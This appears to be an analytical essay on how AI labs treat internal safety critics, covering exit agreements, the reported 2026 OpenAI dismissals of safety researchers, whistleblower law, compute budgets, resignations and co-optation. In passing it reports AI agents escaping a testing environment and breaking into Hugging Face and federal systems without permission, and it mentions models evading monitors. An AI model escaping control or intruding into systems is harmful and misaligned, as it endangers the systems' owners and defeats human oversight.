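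Aschenbrenner is an odd example of a critic who cares too little about leaks, because he wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more closely. However, a person can be right about a company's security and still break its rules on sharing documents.

The following month, Vox reported on the papers OpenAI gave to departing staff. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that summarises the report, the papers included non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, and anyone who refused to sign could lose their equity, including shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that the clause should not have been there. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

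In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that some of the company's standard severance agreements had also contained such clauses and that it was removing them. He added that Anthropic would not enforce the old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

While these agreements were in force, a former employee's silence was poor evidence that the person had no criticisms. A count based on public statements will therefore probably understate how many critics left the labs before mid-2024.

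In June 2024 a group of current and former AI lab staff, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter to the labs. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* called for an end to non-disparagement clauses that bar criticism over risks, an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, and no retaliation against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

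Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to this last request. He argued that it would let staff decide for themselves which secrets to reveal, and that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings. A lab that hires pessimists should take this objection seriously, because reviewers will find fewer errors if colleagues don't trust them with bad news. However, the letter made publication a last resort, and a company can make it less likely by giving staff other ways to raise concerns.

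### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

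Both men also worked on monitorability, how well people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. According to Free Press Journal, Astra's design improves performance but makes its reasoning less visible. OpenAI treated The Information's article as a possible leak and looked for the source.

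In September, OpenAI's security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. The security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by Free Press Journal. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. It reportedly found that their chats with him were set to delete messages automatically (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

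The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not describe them or connect the dismissals to METR.

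A week later the researchers answered in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source for The Information and said they did not know who was. They argued that they had no motive, because the article had undermined their own efforts to get several companies to limit designs that people cannot monitor. Their explanations of the individual dismissals differ a good deal:

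- Korbak said OpenAI told him, aloud and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, nobody had handled an investigation like this before, OpenAI was still writing its policies as the work went on, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni was negotiating commitments on monitorability with other companies. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
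- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

Korbak describes an authorised exchange that the company later judged improper. Wang's account does not involve any disclosure to an outsider. OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work required a high degree of trust. Balesni maintained that OpenAI had fired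 the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could have approved of Korbak's contact with METR but objected to a particular message or to the app he used. He could also have broken a rule that nobody had explained to him.

### What outsiders cannot check

The public does not know what the three told Greenblatt or METR. If the messages were deleted automatically, OpenAI may not know all of it either. OpenAI has not published the rules that applied in the summer of 2026, or said whether other employees did the same things and kept their jobs.

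The disappearing messages are weaker evidence of leaking than they may seem. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee is a leaker, and that 80% of leakers use disappearing messages. If 60% of innocent safety researchers also use them, finding them raises the chance only to about 13%. If 10% of innocent researchers use them, it rises to 47%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the discovery means little until investigators know how common the habit is among innocent researchers.

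Someone with access could verify several claims in the researchers' letter. There should be a record of Wang's request to the IT department, and the executive would remember her message. Balesni's managers could say whether he had checked with them. An employer may have good reasons to keep such evidence private, including model security and the privacy of the people involved, so OpenAI's refusal to give details does not show that it has no evidence.

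Nobody outside the company can yet measure the dismissals' effect on colleagues. The letter says communications about the dismissals have made staff afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". These are the views of three people with a grievance, but it is plausible that employees who cannot tell which conversation led to a dismissal may avoid all such conversations, including those the company wants.

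There is also evidence that OpenAI does not dismiss people merely for asking to slow down. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, although OpenAI also endorsed it. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three researchers as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny, which could put them in more direct conflict with managers than signing the statement would.

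On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November. The representatives called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which goes further than the researchers' own account, since the three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside.

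### Who the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for this situation. It applies to developers of the largest AI models and protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including an AI escaping its developer's control.

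Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

SB 53 does not list evaluators, independent researchers or journalists as recipients of protected disclosures, so a message to METR or Greenblatt would not be protected whistleblowing merely because it concerned safety. Korbak and his colleagues would have a stronger claim if they had first reported a qualifying danger to a manager and could show that this report contributed to their dismissal.

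The law also covers some pessimists' worries more clearly than others. A researcher who finds that a model now in use can evade its monitors might well be reporting a specific danger. It would be much harder to show a specific danger for a researcher who expects the company's methods to fail on a superintelligence in 2029.

Other California laws fill some of the gaps. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or to a supervisor. Section 980 restricts when employers may ask to see workers' personal accounts and messages, but makes an exception for material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation. The scope of that exception would matter in a dispute over Signal chats.

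Federal protection is patchy. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. Neither protects reports of dangers that break no law. To address this, senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover reports about AI security flaws and serious dangers to the public, with remedies that include reinstatement and double back pay.

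British whistleblowing law, which matters for Google DeepMind, protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and reveals a danger to someone's health or safety. This protection applies whether or not they work in AI safety, and the law voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. Reports to an employer or an official regulator qualify most easily, while disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions.

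OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In the same month, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, and promised an anonymous way to report breaches of those rules. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would prevent staff from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that the clause existed. These policies help staff who have a complaint, but are less useful to a researcher who only wants to know whether METR may see a particular set of logs.

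### Whether pessimists leak more

Someone who expects a catastrophe has a motive to break confidentiality if doing so might prevent it. But a pessimist who hopes to influence a lab's decisions also has a strong reason to keep its secrets, since one leak could end their access. Comparing these motives cannot settle whether pessimists disclose secrets more often than other staff, and no lab has published figures on this.

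Few of the people in the famous cases were clearly alignment pessimists, so those cases do not settle the question either. Gebru and Mitchell studied harms that AI was already causing. Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that he was very optimistic about solving the technical problem of aligning superintelligence. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that the industry does not yet know how to develop models safely if it cannot monitor them. That is a serious doubt about one kind of model, but not a prediction that present methods will fail.

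Many people disclose secrets for reasons other than concern about AI risk. Meta said in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information, and did not suggest that AI risk was a factor. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Free Press Journal's report on the OpenAI dismissals also mentions an OpenAI engineer whom the authorities accuse of bugging a meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

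Even a count of dismissals could mislead. The share of a group that a lab dismisses for leaking in a year is roughly

Dismissal rate = B × F × D

where B is the share who break a secrecy rule, F is the chance that the lab finds out, and D is the chance that it then dismisses the person. Suppose 2% of pessimists and 2% of other staff break a rule each year, and the lab dismisses everyone it catches. If it catches half of the pessimists, because they talk to outside evaluators and investigators look there first, but only a tenth of the others, it will dismiss 1% of pessimists and 0.2% of other staff. Pessimists would look five times as likely to leak when they were no more likely at all.

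Small numbers make the comparison harder still. A lab with 18 pessimists and an annual breach rate of 2% per person would expect about one breach every three years. If the rate were twice as high, it would expect about two in the same period. Managers would need decades of records to tell these rates apart, so they would do better to judge each candidate's record of keeping confidences.

### Contract terms that would help both sides

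Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A lab could include in the contract a list of what employees may share and with whom. For example, employees might be allowed to send METR test logs and incident reports, and to discuss safety commitments but not model designs with researchers at other labs. The list would never cover everything, so it should name someone who can approve an unlisted exchange in writing within two working days. If the lab later tightened the rules, the new ones would apply only from the day it told staff.

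The contract could also require employees to hold these conversations on a company system that keeps the messages. If Korbak and METR had used one for everything, both he and OpenAI would now have a record to point to. Outside researchers may be less frank if they know a lab can read the exchange later, but they can still give their general opinions elsewhere. In return, the lab could agree not to ask for an employee's personal phone unless it had written grounds for suspecting that employee.

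A separate clause should exempt from secrecy any report that the law protects, and should let employees publish opinions of the company's methods that reveal no secrets. Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic is a partial model. The clause should also prevent the company from taking back earned shares in any dispute over criticism.

The hardest term for managers to accept would be a review of dismissals by someone outside management. The lab and its staff could jointly choose a reviewer, such as a retired judge, who would sign a secrecy agreement and see all the evidence. If managers suspected an employee of leaking, they could cut off the employee's access that day and keep paying them until the reviewer decided. This would protect the lab against a real spy without making a dismissal depend on the word of managers the employee had criticised. The reviewer should ask whether the employee broke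 a rule that existed at the time, and whether the lab had treated other employees the same way for doing the same thing.

The contract would have to specify what happens if the reviewer sides with the employee. Reinstatement may be unrealistic once managers have stopped trusting the employee. The lab could instead guarantee a year's pay and let the employee say publicly that the reviewer found no breach.

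## What internal critics have changed

A contract can protect a critic's job without giving the critic any influence. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways to respond to an organisation that is getting worse, leaving ("exit") or staying and complaining ("voice"). He argued that managers listen more to people who might leave, but that complaints lose force if the people who care most leave first.

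### The Superalignment team

OpenAI once gave worried researchers much of what they could ask for. In July 2023 it admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligence and set up the Superalignment team to look for one. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there.

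Ten months later the team no longer existed. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the 20%. The team drew on the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. It still published a paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

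One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. If the company had 100,000 chips in July 2023, the promise could have meant 20,000 chips in each of the four years, 5,000 in each year, or 1,000 in each of the first three years and 17,000 in the last. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1% in its first year and still kept its promise.

Most of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. According to Kahn's sources, he had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments about chips. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of chips from the start. If that source is right, even a co-founder on the board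 could not get his team the resources the company had publicly promised.

Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's formal departure. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it had begun integrating their work more deeply with its other research weeks earlier. That would mean the reorganisation started before either leader's resignation became public.

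Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make later, more powerful models safe. That would not reassure alignment pessimists, who worry mostly about those later models.

### How many safety staff left OpenAI

The best figure for attrition comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the long-term safety of very capable AI and within months, by August, about 16 remained. Kokotajlo said nobody had coordinated the departures and described them as people "individually giving up".

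This is one critic's count of a small group. In Goldman's report, OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate crucial, but it did not offer a different figure. The count should also be compared with departures among OpenAI's other researchers. If 20% of them left over the same months, six of the 30 would probably have left anyway, and only eight of the 14 departures would need a special explanation. The count also doesn't show how many of those who left were pessimists.

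There seems to be no newer count for OpenAI, and no count at all for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Several people have left those two labs in 2026 and publicly explained why, but calculating an attrition rate would also require the number of similar colleagues who stayed.

Kokotajlo did not regret joining OpenAI. He thought he had "probably made a positive difference" there, but wished he had left before the board crisis. As he described it, the plan in 2022 was to evaluate the long-term risks, get companies to make voluntary commitments about dangerous models, and use the results as a template for laws. He called OpenAI's 2024 opposition to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. Staff who persuade a company to study a danger may still fail to persuade it to respond as they want.

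### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, not on safety. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Nolan, although he thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger better than OpenAI's.

The next day, Coxon made a more limited criticism of Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He added that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and helped people justify pressing on. His main warning was about where the race was heading, and he did not accuse Anthropic of a particular breach, though politicians have called him a whistleblower.

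Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he could say that he no longer gained from a higher valuation of the company, although he still owned OpenAI equity. His resignation post had more than 115 million views by the following evening, and few other statements about AI safety are likely to have been viewed as often. Colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, which probably helped the post spread.

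*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action that week. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of treating the matter as pressing. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

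Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said within days that AI development needed to slow down. But by early October Congress had not acted, and President Trump had signed an agreement that set out voluntary steps and largely let the companies police themselves, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

New York City's council considered ten AI bills at a hearing on 5 October. Coxon attended at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Coxon told the council that AI now writes most of the code at the labs and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified by video under subpoena.

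OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also agreed to appear after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). SpaceX's AI unit stayed away despite a subpoena, but SpaceX testified later that month, as CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) reports. When Menin asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was remotely acceptable, an answer Menin called "flippant at best".

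### How much of this Coxon caused

Much of what the industry and the government did after Coxon resigned had begun earlier. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that their models had broken into real computer systems, and more than a thousand lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI's leaders voiced alarm in the days before the resignation. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published his 12 September essay calling for a slowdown, but the essay's argument did not depend on him.

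Work in Congress had also started before Coxon's warning. After the warning, Senator Ted Cruz mentioned a bill on catastrophic AI risks that he was preparing with Senate majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had said in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026).

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists a January Fox News poll in which 59% of registered voters already said the use of AI was moving too quickly. In an Economist/YouGov poll in early October, 71% said AI was advancing too quickly. The 12-point difference does not measure Coxon's influence, because the polls worded the question differently and the break-ins and the resignation both happened between them.

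Menin credited whistleblowers with the world's knowledge of AI's dangers. However, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) notes that the hearing also followed a string of incidents in which AI agents had entered systems, including those of several federal agencies, without permission. The council would have had good reason to question the companies even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

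The best evidence that Coxon made a difference is that lawmakers reacted more broadly to his warning than to earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, according to BNN Bloomberg. Those who reacted included people who do not often argue forcefully about AI. However, some of the earlier warnings came before the summer's incidents, and those incidents may have made politicians readier to listen. Coxon probably made the response faster and larger, but there is much less evidence that he changed what anyone eventually did.

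Coxon has not claimed much success. He said at Stanford in November that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind" (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). He now favours pressuring governments, which he considers more effective than protesting at individual companies. He also said that the labs "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees won't leave in large numbers. If that is right, the threat of resignations already affects what labs say in public, and staff might be able to use it to get a firmer commitment to slowing down.

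Other researchers who resign are unlikely to get a similar response. Several had already left labs with similar warnings and received far less attention, and each new resignation is likely to be less newsworthy than the last. Because people who leave can rarely go back, staying keeps more options open. But the option to resign loses value if they wait until the important decisions have been made, which is roughly what Kokotajlo regretted doing.

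### Decisions changed from within

Pauses in training are the best candidate for a change influenced by people who stayed. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins, and attributes this partly to the growing concern behind the staff letter. This is weak evidence that critics caused the pauses, because the break-ins alone were reason enough. The pauses were also limited, as OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time.

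Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is a clearer sacrifice, but there is even less evidence that critics caused it. Worried employees may have argued for a delay, but Amodei might have made the same decision without them.

There is better evidence that criticism changed OpenAI's exit agreements. Within days of Vox's report that departing staff could lose their shares for criticising the company, Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and promised to correct the paperwork. The timing and his apology make it very likely that the publicity caused the change. But former employees and a journalist brought it about, and it affected how OpenAI treats former staff, not how it develops AI.

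OpenAI also announced a new safety committee 11 days after Leike resigned. The headline of Morris (2024), *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, links the committee to staff anger over the end of the old safety team. The resignations may well have sped up the decision, but OpenAI had just abolished its best-known safety team and had reason to replace it anyway.

Turner told the New York council that, while still at Google DeepMind, he tried and failed to stop a contract between Google and the Pentagon. He sent Demis Hassabis, who ran the lab, 25 pages of proposed terms and safeguards, but Google signed before senior policy staff had finished reading them, according to Stan's summary of his testimony. This is only Turner's side of the story. If it is accurate, sending detailed proposals to the head of the lab was not enough to make the company wait for the review.

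### Why failures are easier to see

A researcher who persuades a manager to delay a risky test usually has no reason to publicise it, and may be breaking a secrecy rule by doing so. A researcher who fails may resign and write an open letter. The public therefore hears about a larger share of the failures. If outsiders judged by the cases they know about, the success rate they would see is

Apparent success rate = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

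where

- s is the true share of objections that change a decision
- a is the chance that a success becomes public
- b is the chance that a failure becomes public.

Suppose 15% of objections succeed, the break-even rate for hiring the hypothetical pessimist in the earlier model. If 2% of the successes and 10% of the failures become public, only about 3% of the publicly known objections will have succeeded. A lab where critics are influential enough to be worth hiring could therefore look to outsiders like one where they almost never succeed.

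If the true rate were 5%, the apparent rate would be about 1%. With only a dozen or so public cases, nobody could tell these two labs apart, even though hiring the pessimist would be worthwhile at only one of them. The short list of known successes is therefore poor evidence that staying is useless.

Other biases can make internal critics seem more influential than they are. A lab that wants to look careful may advertise when it listened, and people who stay have a motive to believe that they matter. Some influence leaves no trace, however, because managers drop a plan when they expect their staff to object. A reliable estimate would need a private record of objections and what happened to each.

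### Arrangements that would give critics influence

A budget would help only if the lab defined it better than OpenAI defined the 20%. The lab could promise safety researchers a stated number of chip-hours each quarter, publish how many they received, and require managers to explain any shortfall to the board. It would also have to raise the amount as its total computing power grew. If that total doubles every year, a fixed allocation that starts at 20% falls to 2.5% after three years.

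The Superalignment team had access to the board through Sutskever and lost it when he lost his. A lab could attach that access to a post instead of a person, for example by having its head of alignment meet the directors every month without the chief executive. The directors would also need a power they could realistically use. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman but could not uphold the decision against a staff revolt. Delaying one release for 30 days would provoke much less resistance. The OpenAI committee that Christiano joined reportedly has the final say on releases, which is a greater power than a 30-day delay.

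New York's proposal to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay would reward people who report violations, but it wouldn't help a researcher who thinks a legal release is reckless.

A lab could require a written reply to those objections. Before a major release or contract, designated reviewers could each submit up to two pages of objections, and the executive in charge would have to answer them before the decision took effect. Under such a rule, Google could still have rejected Turner's terms, but it would have had to answer him before signing. Executives might send empty replies, so a board member or an outside evaluator should read a sample and be able to return the bad ones.

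The exchange would take executives' time, so the rule should cover only the few decisions that are hard to reverse. It would also produce the missing record of objections, so after a year or two the lab could count how many had changed a decision and how many had turned out to be right. An outside evaluator could publish the totals without revealing what the objections were about.

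## Whether hired pessimists keep their views

Pessimists hired by a lab might stop objecting within three years, even if the lab promised a written reply to every objection. They might have learned that the methods work better than they had expected, or they might have become reluctant to criticise people they like and a company they partly own. Opponents of joining labs worry about the second possibility, which they call co-optation. An organisation co-opts its critics when it absorbs them and so weakens their opposition without changing course.

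### What the Tennessee Valley Authority gave away

The sociologist Philip Selznick made the idea famous in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, sell cheap electricity and help farmers in a poor part of the American South. Private power companies opposed it, so it needed local allies. Two of its three directors, David Lilienthal and Harcourt Morgan, decided to run its farm programmes with the region's land-grant colleges, public institutions that taught agriculture and advised farmers. They also agreed that Morgan should control those programmes, according to the encyclopedia article *Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA)*.

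The TVA thus absorbed the colleges and gave them a large say over fertiliser, erosion control and demonstration farms. In return it gained allies who helped protect its electricity business. Selznick concluded that these allies changed the TVA a good deal. The colleges were close to the better-off farmers and their lobby, and the TVA's farm work came to favour the same people. The TVA had also bought about 121,000 acres more than it needed around its first reservoir, but at later reservoirs its policy was to leave as much land as possible in private hands. The farm interests wanted this change, although the TVA's work with displaced families also contributed to it.

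Half a century later, Selznick's *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (2000) still warned that co-optation can compromise too many of an organisation's own goals. Historians have since re-examined the TVA case. *Power Plays* emphasises the political conflicts of the New Deal and "ruthless domination" in the TVA's early years, so the bargain with the colleges may explain less than Selznick thought.

In Selznick's account the newcomers changed the organisation, whereas people fear that a lab will change the pessimist who joins it. The colleges kept their own staff, money and political allies, so the TVA had to make real concessions to them. A pessimist, by contrast, usually resigns from an outside post to take the job. A lone recruit is closer to a weaker kind of co-optation that Selznick also described, in which an organisation gives people a visible place without sharing power. *The Contestation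 of Tech Ethics* (2021) describes a similar pattern in which companies adopt parts of their critics' ideas and gain their support without giving them authority over decisions.

A lab could pass any test of whether its pessimists keep their views and still ignore all of them. It could give a recruit some of the colleges' strength by borrowing the person from a university or an evaluator for two years, with a guaranteed post to return to.

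### Why a pessimist might soften

Company shares are the most obvious reason a hired pessimist's views might change. Suppose a pessimist owns $3 million of shares and has to advise on a delay that would probably cut the company's value by 2%, costing them $60,000. Even if they never think about the money, they may find the case for delay a little less convincing than they otherwise would.

A salary can have the same effect on someone who owns no shares. A person who needs a lab's pay to cover a large mortgage can't easily resign, and may avoid arguments that could end in resignation.

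Friendship probably matters at least as much as owning shares, because criticising a safety plan can mean criticising a colleague who spent a year on it. An Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company thought the shares had a tiny effect compared with other pressures, such as having a secure, high-status job, enjoying being in the know and not wanting to hurt people's feelings, but admitted that outsiders had no reason to take this on trust.

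People also like to think they chose well. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do an hour of dull tasks and then tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Students who received $1 for saying so later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, while students who got only $1 had to find another justification. By this reasoning, a pessimist who joins a lab to reduce risk has a stronger need to believe that the lab is reducing it than one who joins for the money and can go on thinking that the lab is reckless.

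Limits on public speech and lack of time at first change only what outsiders hear. A researcher who needs approval to publish, or who works sixty hours a week, may publish nothing for two years without changing their mind. But publishing also exposes a person's reasoning to critics. A pessimist who doesn't publish hears mostly from colleagues, so their private view may drift too.

### How taking a side changes judgement

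The best evidence that a paid role can change what people sincerely believe comes from accounting. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 professional auditors judged five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Nobody paid them to approve anything, and they knew the study was about auditor independence.

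The second experiment tested whether people could set a role aside. It put 112 volunteers in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and one agent for each of them. They all read the same information about a company, and the agents advised their clients on its price. Each agent then privately gave the experimenter a valuation, and earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

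| | Average private valuation by sellers' agents | Average private valuation by buyers' agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment (pay varied) | $17.6 million | $9.8 million | $7.8 million |
| Third experiment (closeness varied) | $16.5 million | $11.3 million | $5.2 million |

Agents who had an incentive to be accurate still favoured their own side. They knew their roles had affected them but underestimated how much. In the second experiment, their estimates of the bias added up to about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. In the third, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were.

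Working for one side was enough to shift agents' private valuations. Some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them afterwards, but these differences had no significant effect. Closeness to the client also had no significant effect in the third experiment, where some agents never met their clients and others spent a few minutes chatting with them about hobbies and home towns.

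This suggests that a pessimist who refuses shares would still be open to influence. But the experiments are a poor guide to how much shares or friendship matter at a lab. The agents stood to gain only a few dollars and had only a few minutes to form a friendship. Each experiment divided just 56 agents among three conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The volunteers also had no earlier opinion of the company, whereas a pessimist may have spent ten years defending theirs.

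The role effect could help a lab. Auditors who thought they were working for an investor were stricter, so a pessimist who reports to the board may stay more critical than one who reports to the executive in charge of the release. The lab should not rely on asking reviewers whether they feel independent. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

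### Facebook's privacy critics

In January 2019 Facebook announced that it was hiring three privacy campaigners: Nate Cardozo of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who would work on WhatsApp; Robyn Greene of New America's Open Technology Institute; and Nathan White of the digital-rights group Access Now. *Why Facebook Just Hired One of Its Biggest Critics* (Corbett, 2019) notes that Cardozo had once written that Facebook's "business model depends on our collective confusion and apathy about privacy". A few months later Facebook hired Kevin Bankston, who had been a lead lawyer in lawsuits over American government wiretapping.

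The four still held their views when they joined Facebook. Cardozo said that his future colleagues knew "exactly how I feel" about privacy and encryption, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Taps Key Lawyers To Navigate Privacy Issues*. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who knew the first three, said "They're ethical, and they're on the right side" (Schneier (2019), in *Facebook's New Privacy Hires*). Others doubted that the recruits would have much power. In a 2019 Washington Post article that NDTV republished, the transparency advocate Alex Howard pointed out that Bankston would not be among the top executives and that the recruits could no longer speak freely from outside. He said a cynic might conclude that Facebook was removing prominent advocates from the national debate.

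The recruits may have helped Facebook stick to its plan for end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading users' messages, but they can't have been the source of the idea. Reports of a plan to extend encryption had appeared less than a week before Facebook announced the first three hires, according to VentureBeat (2019). Facebook, now called Meta, made it the default on Messenger nearly five years later, in December 2023. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026) instead credits the public outcry after Meta gave police the messages of a Nebraska teenager whom prosecutors then charged over an abortion.

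On Instagram, however, Meta retreated from encryption. A senior privacy executive, Rob Sherman, had told Fight for the Future that default encryption would come to Instagram shortly after Messenger. Meta never finished introducing it, and in 2026 it announced that it would remove the feature in May. It said that few people had opted in, an explanation that Platformer's *Why Meta is retreating from encryption* calls laughable because most users never had the chance. Meta also had internal critics who opposed encryption. Before the 2019 announcement, its head of content policy, Monika Bickert, wrote, "We are about to do a bad thing as a company," because encryption would hide child abuse and terrorist plots. A lab that hires several kinds of critics should expect some of them to offset each other's influence.

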